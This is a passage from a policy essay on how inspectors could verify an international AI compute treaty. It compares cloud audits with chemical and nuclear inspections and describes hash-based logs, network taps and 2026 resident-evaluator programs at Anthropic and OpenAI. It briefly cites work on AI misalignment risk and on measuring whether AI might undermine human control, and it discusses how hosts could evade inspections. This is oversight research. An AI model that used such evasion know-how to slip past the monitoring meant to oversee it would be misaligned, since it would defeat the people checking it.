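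The government was still cautious about setting an example. It signed the protocol in June 1998, but the protocol did not take effect until January 2009. Under the 2006 law, setting a good example for other countries is not a sufficient reason to allow environmental sampling.

Industry support may have helped the chemical treaty through the Senate, but the U.S. Senate (1997) still attached 28 conditions to its approval, including the warrants and the ban on exporting samples. Another condition restricted what American intelligence agencies could tell the inspectorate. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for those agencies to tell inspectors about a secret data center in China.

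A company's willingness to accept inspectors therefore removes one obstacle, but others depend on what the government wants. Congress could write more generous rules for an AI treaty, although it could not override the Constitution's limits on searches. A president who wanted the treaty would use the exclusions sparingly.

### The case against the precedent

An opponent can accept nearly everything hyperscalers have done with auditors and still deny that it is relevant to treaty inspectors. Companies tolerate auditors because everyone involved has compatible interests. The company wants a good report, the customer wants a safe service, and the auditor wants to be rehired the next year. Rivals in a treaty inspection would have no such compatible interests.

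A rival government would help choose the inspectors. They would come because the host country might be lying, so they could not rely on the company's explanations, and good paperwork might make them more suspicious that something was missing. The inspection would not help the company win customers. The inspectors would report what they learned to a government that was trying to overtake American AI and might one day fight the United States.

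Inspectors could gather useful intelligence without stealing anything. According to the Congressional Record, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who sat on a presidential intelligence advisory board, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 partly because American inspectors would bring back information to compare with what the intelligence agencies had. A Chinese official could support inspections of data centers in Virginia for the same reason.

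On this view, experience with auditors might even make a hyperscaler more resistant to foreign inspectors. Its security staff know how much a skilled outsider can learn from a network diagram, and its lawyers have years of practice narrowing the scope of audits.

Opponents of the chemical treaty raised many of these objections. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that inspectors would demand an exhaustive look at companies' plants, products, files and databases. Other opponents argued that any inspection exposed a company to industrial espionage, and some estimated that the treaty might affect 7,700 American companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues*. The chemical industry supported the treaty anyway, so many of the companies that would have to host inspectors evidently found the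 intrusion tolerable.

Negotiators could address some of the opposing argument by letting the host reject particular inspectors, restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and keeping raw findings from member governments. They could not remove the suspicion that the host might be cheating, because inspectors visit to check for that. But the main suspect would often be the state rather than the company, and a company that had followed the rules might welcome an inspection that cleared it.

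Neither argument treats every inspector alike, so it helps to try both on four visits.

### A Chinese official in Virginia

Suppose a Chinese official arrives at an AWS data center in Virginia to check the serial numbers of 20,000 accelerators against the treaty's register. AWS would know how to escort the visitor, and the serial numbers themselves would reveal very little.

This visit casts the most doubt on the third premise. The official would presumably report to Beijing regardless of the confidentiality rules. An American visa ban would not deter someone ordered to leak a secret, and China would be unlikely to compensate the US government for the leak. The visit also casts doubt on the fifth premise, because the president could reject the official by name even if AWS were willing. Under the chemical act, the president can object to an inspector who might endanger the country's "economic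 well-being," which an official from a competitor in AI arguably would.

The opposing argument works well for this case, but it goes too far if it implies that the United States would never accept such a visitor. Soviet inspectors spent years outside a defense plant in Utah. In 1997, senators considered a condition that would have required the government to reject every chemical weapons inspector from countries that had supported terrorism or violated American nonproliferation law. One opposing senator warned that other countries would respond by rejecting all American inspectors. The Senate left the condition out of the final resolution, and the government kept its right to object to individual inspectors.

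### An American official at Alibaba

The precedent argument would need a separate record for Chinese companies to cover the reverse case, in which an American official inspects a data center that Alibaba, the Chinese cloud provider, runs near Beijing. The first premise is about hyperscalers, and AWS's audits are not evidence of how Alibaba would behave.

Chinese companies have admitted American export officers, who came from a rival government and suspected possible deceit. This partial precedent counts against the argument that companies would refuse foreign inspectors. But the companies wanted American goods. If Alibaba could buy enough good Chinese chips, it would have less reason to admit such officers.

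The fifth premise is even harder to defend here than in Virginia. In 2007 China prohibited its companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control checks without permission. Even if Alibaba's management wanted a visit from foreign inspectors, it might not have the power to allow one.

The United States would probably value inspections like this one more than any other part of the treaty, but it could hardly get them without accepting Chinese inspectors in return. Whether the Virginia visit happens may therefore depend more on what the United States hopes to learn in Beijing than on AWS's experience with auditors.

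### An employee of an international agency

An international agency's inspector would be easier to accept than a rival country's, since no single rival would give the orders. Nuclear inspections are a much closer precedent than cloud audits. American companies that report under the nuclear agreement must admit IAEA inspectors at short notice, and an official from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission helps licensed sites protect their secrets, according to NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S*. But this precedent is weaker than the rules suggest, since the U.S. government told a Senate committee in 2004 that it had requested every IAEA inspection in the United States since 1993.

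Confidentiality is most at risk. An agency can require its staff to keep secrets, but they could still leave to work for an AI developer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors and limits their employment to seven years, which already causes it to lose expertise. Accountants who audit cloud companies also change jobs, but they usually haven't read their clients' training code.

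International staff may have legal immunity as well. In 1997 the Senate required the United States to withhold half its yearly contribution to the agency if a chemical inspector leaked an American company's secrets, causing a loss, and the agency's head did not waive the inspector's immunity within 270 days. The money would be withheld until the matter was resolved. This gives the agency a strong reason to cooperate, but it would not undo the company's loss.

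The precedent argument works fairly well for a chip count, because the inspectors would have a narrow task, the host could reject anyone it distrusted, and the findings could stay inside the agency. The opposing argument remains fairly strong only if the agency passes all its findings to its members, as Scher and colleagues' draft would require.

### A technician who reports only yes or no

The least intrusive inspector would be a technician from a neutral country who examined a cluster and reported only whether it complied. A rival would learn nothing else, which would answer most of the argument against foreign inspectors.

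This case challenges the fourth premise, because a short report can still require a long inspection. To say honestly that no banned training had taken place, the technician might have to read code and logs that the company showed to nobody else. The technician would then know the company's secret even though the report left it out.

Some of the work could be automated instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

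Even these answers would reveal more when combined. If the auditor tested 100 random chips a day, it could estimate the share of busy chips to within about 10 percentage points, and over several weeks it might see when a large job started and finished. To prevent this, the machine would have to combine the results and release only the final answer. Because a busy chip might be running a chatbot, the puzzles would work best on chips that the operator had declared idle.

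The other difficulty is that a rival government would have to trust the technician completely if the report were only one word. A customer can accept AWS's short public audit report because a longer one supports it. A one-word "yes" would give the rival government nothing to check, and after a "no" the accused state would demand evidence that the technician had promised not to reveal.

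## What a treaty inspectorate could reuse from existing audits

Years of audits have left hyperscalers with inventories, logs, cameras and experienced staff that treaty inspectors could use, though they may not have made the companies more willing to accept foreign inspectors. Auditors normally assume that information from these sources may contain mistakes but has not been falsified. A treaty inspector would have to ask how the host could have falsified the information from each source, and add a check that the host does not control.

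### Inventories and access logs

Inspectors could use a provider's inventory to see where each accelerator should be and start counting immediately. But the operator might show them the same chips twice. Suppose a state declares 1,000 accelerators at each of two sites and has secretly sent half of the 2,000 elsewhere. If inspectors visited the sites a month apart, the operator could truck the remaining 1,000 from one site to the other between visits and change the labels. To prevent this, inspectors could visit both sites on the same day, or put their own numbered seals on the racks at the first site and come back to check them.

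Access logs record who entered each room and when. The provider can easily falsify them by editing its own database, but a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, would expose later edits. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work out the contents from the hash. If the provider sent the inspectorate a hash of each day's log at midnight, inspectors could ask for the log six months later, recalculate the hash and compare the two to see whether anyone had altered the log.

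The hash would not show whether the log was accurate when the provider made it. A guard might have let a crew in through the loading dock without badges, so inspectors would want their own camera at every door. If the log listed 40 people and the cameras had recorded 43, inspectors could ask about the other three.

### Cameras, escorts and compliance staff

The operator can re-aim its own cameras, switch them off or replace one night's recording with another's, so inspectors would need their own cameras, though they could reuse the mounts and wiring. The host might worry about pictures of its data halls going abroad, so the recordings could stay in the building, in a cabinet with one lock for each side, and only their hashes would leave.

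Escort procedures are the most reusable part of existing audits. They are designed to protect the host's secrets, and they don't require inspectors to believe what an escort says. An escort could still steer inspectors away from a room the host doesn't want seen, so the inspectors should choose the route, and the escort should have to record every refusal and the reason for it. The host may also worry that a rival will recruit or threaten an inspector. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, suggests that the host could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

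A large cloud provider's compliance staff know which engineer to call and where the maintenance records are, which could save inspectors days. But they are used to presenting the company in a good light, and their government might prosecute them for revealing a state secret. Even honest staff might not know about a hidden training run, because the operator has no reason to tell the people who deal with auditors. Inspectors should use them as guides and then question technicians, guards and electricians in private, as American reviewers already do at cleared contractors.

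### Evidence stores and confidentiality terms

FedRAMP's machine-readable evidence could give an inspectorate a format that its software can process, but most of the data comes from the provider's own systems. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep records of AI workloads and verify what their customers are doing. That could work well for a government regulating those customers, but a treaty inspector would have to compare the provider's records with independent measurements, because the provider might be complicit in a violation. For example, if the records showed 10,000 H100s idle all weekend while the inspectorate's own meter showed the building drawing 10 megawatts, the provider would have to explain the difference.

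A treaty inspectorate could reuse the parts of auditors' confidentiality agreements that define what is secret and set out who may read, copy and store it. These agreements depend on courts that can punish the auditor, so the treaty would need other penalties for inspectors whom a foreign government protects.

Even an inspectorate with loyal staff could lose secrets to hackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate holding a register of every large AI cluster in the United States and China would attract much more capable attackers.

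### A layout for two states that distrust each other

Audits offer nothing comparable to an independent record of what the machines computed, so an inspectorate would have to build one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how to add such a record to existing data centers:

1. **Recording.** Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and calculate hashes of it. Both sides receive the hashes, but only the operator keeps the traffic itself.
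2. **Challenge.** Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. **Rerun.** The operator loads that data into a group of computers inside its own data center that has no ordinary connection to the outside. Each side has its own equipment there, which checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. **Answer.** The two sides' machines compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short answer in a fixed format goes to both sides.

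An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different result, or the two machines' results don't match, the sides investigate.

Under the draft's design, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft relies on parts that people can inspect, such as a glass splitter that sends the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits, so the operator can confirm that the tap is sending only hashes. The operator's own gateway also re-sends the signal at irregular times to disrupt any message hidden in the timing.

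Much of a hyperscaler's physical security would be useful to a treaty inspectorate. The draft calls for constant monitoring of the outer perimeter, of everyone who enters, and of the devices they touch. Inspectors would randomly check the optical parts and any seals. Seals would be only one layer of protection, because a very capable state might defeat them.

The draft suggests that states and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a cluster with $1 billion of hardware, those limits are $100 million and $10 million. The draft also aims for installation within weeks or months. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious effort is probably a safer guide, since parts of this system are still only ideas.

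The network taps would be easiest to use on finished models, which can run on groups of a few hundred accelerators with little traffic between groups. Training spreads over many more machines, so inspectors would have to put a single boundary around the whole cluster or build taps that could handle far more traffic. A treaty that mainly limits training would therefore need one of these harder options.

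A failed check might also come from a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the inspectorate treated every fault as cheating, the treaty would soon collapse, but if it excused every fault, a cheater could blame its violations on bugs. The draft says the two sides need to test for typical false alarms and agree beforehand how to investigate them, but it leaves the investigation procedure for later.

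### Private assessors and the Gujarat experiment

Accredited private firms could do some of the routine work, such as checking inventories against the racks and inspecting seals. The United States has already asked FedRAMP-recognized assessors to certify foreign data centers under its export rules. But the provider hires and pays its FedRAMP assessor, so a treaty would need assessors with less reason to please the provider.

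In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to reduce that conflict of interest. They ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. The sample contained 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organization that evaluates development programs. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

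- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, again chosen at random.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. The new rules made auditors more truthful and sharply reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants under the new rules cut their pollution, perhaps because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

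The experiment is good evidence that private auditors respond to who picks, pays and checks them. It can't show which change mattered most, because the same plants received all of them. A treaty inspectorate could copy all the changes by assigning audit firms to data centers by lot, paying them from members' contributions and sending its own staff to repeat some of the checks.

A treaty inspectorate would probably gain less from repeating audits than Gujarat did. Auditors in Gujarat routinely misreported. If the inspectorate repeated 10% of all audits, a firm that falsified 20 reports would have about an 88% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. A state hiding a single training run might need only one false report, which would have a 10% chance of being rechecked.

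The plants' own government also had no evident reason to help them deceive the auditors. Under a treaty, the host government might order an auditor to lie, and random assignment would not help if every firm in the pool had to obey that government. An inspectorate could send a firm from the host country together with one from a rival country, though the host might object to the foreign firm as strongly as to a foreign inspector.

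Private firms also need a clear question to answer. A pollution auditor compares a reading with a legal limit, and an assessor could likewise compare a chip count with a register. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If a treaty required assessors to certify that a training run was safe, they would have to make a judgment that nobody yet knows how to standardize.

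### Resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two AI developers let outsiders see much more than a cloud auditor does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access." A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

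The table compares three of the arrangements. The Anthropic terms come from a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and statements quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

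| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, but not customer data, privileged legal material or, normally, model architecture | A handful of models, selected safety tests, and transcripts from earlier training and testing | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
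| What the company can redact | Material in predefined categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| Other limits on publication | None announced; Anthropic has no veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
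| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | How much access it really had | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

Two reports that METR published in October and November show how redaction can work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing.

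METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader scope than the predefined categories it had announced in October.

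The two reports probably differ because the October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had much deeper access and so had more secrets to leave out. Treaty inspectors would also have to leave secrets out of their reports. The public may accept METR's conclusion because it trusts METR, but a rival government would want the evidence too.

Critics said OpenAI had given its evaluators too little access. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI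 replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz thought the program fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed it because OpenAI had admitted the evaluators voluntarily.

These arrangements are the best evidence so far that AI developers will let outsiders study how they train models, which cloud audits do not cover. But both companies are AI developers, so a METR employee with a desk at Anthropic does not learn how many accelerators are in an AWS data hall, and AWS has not promised to admit anyone. The companies also invited the evaluators, none of whom represents a rival government.

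Money is still a problem, as it was in Gujarat. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay evaluators, but neither exists as a source of money yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support resident evaluators.

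A treaty could borrow Apollo's rule about conversations with staff. If a technician told an inspector that a hall had run all summer, the inspectorate could formally ask the host state to confirm or deny it, and report any refusal to answer. Transluce has the right to give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty could adapt this right, but the committee receiving an inspector's full report would have to be outside the company and independent of its government.
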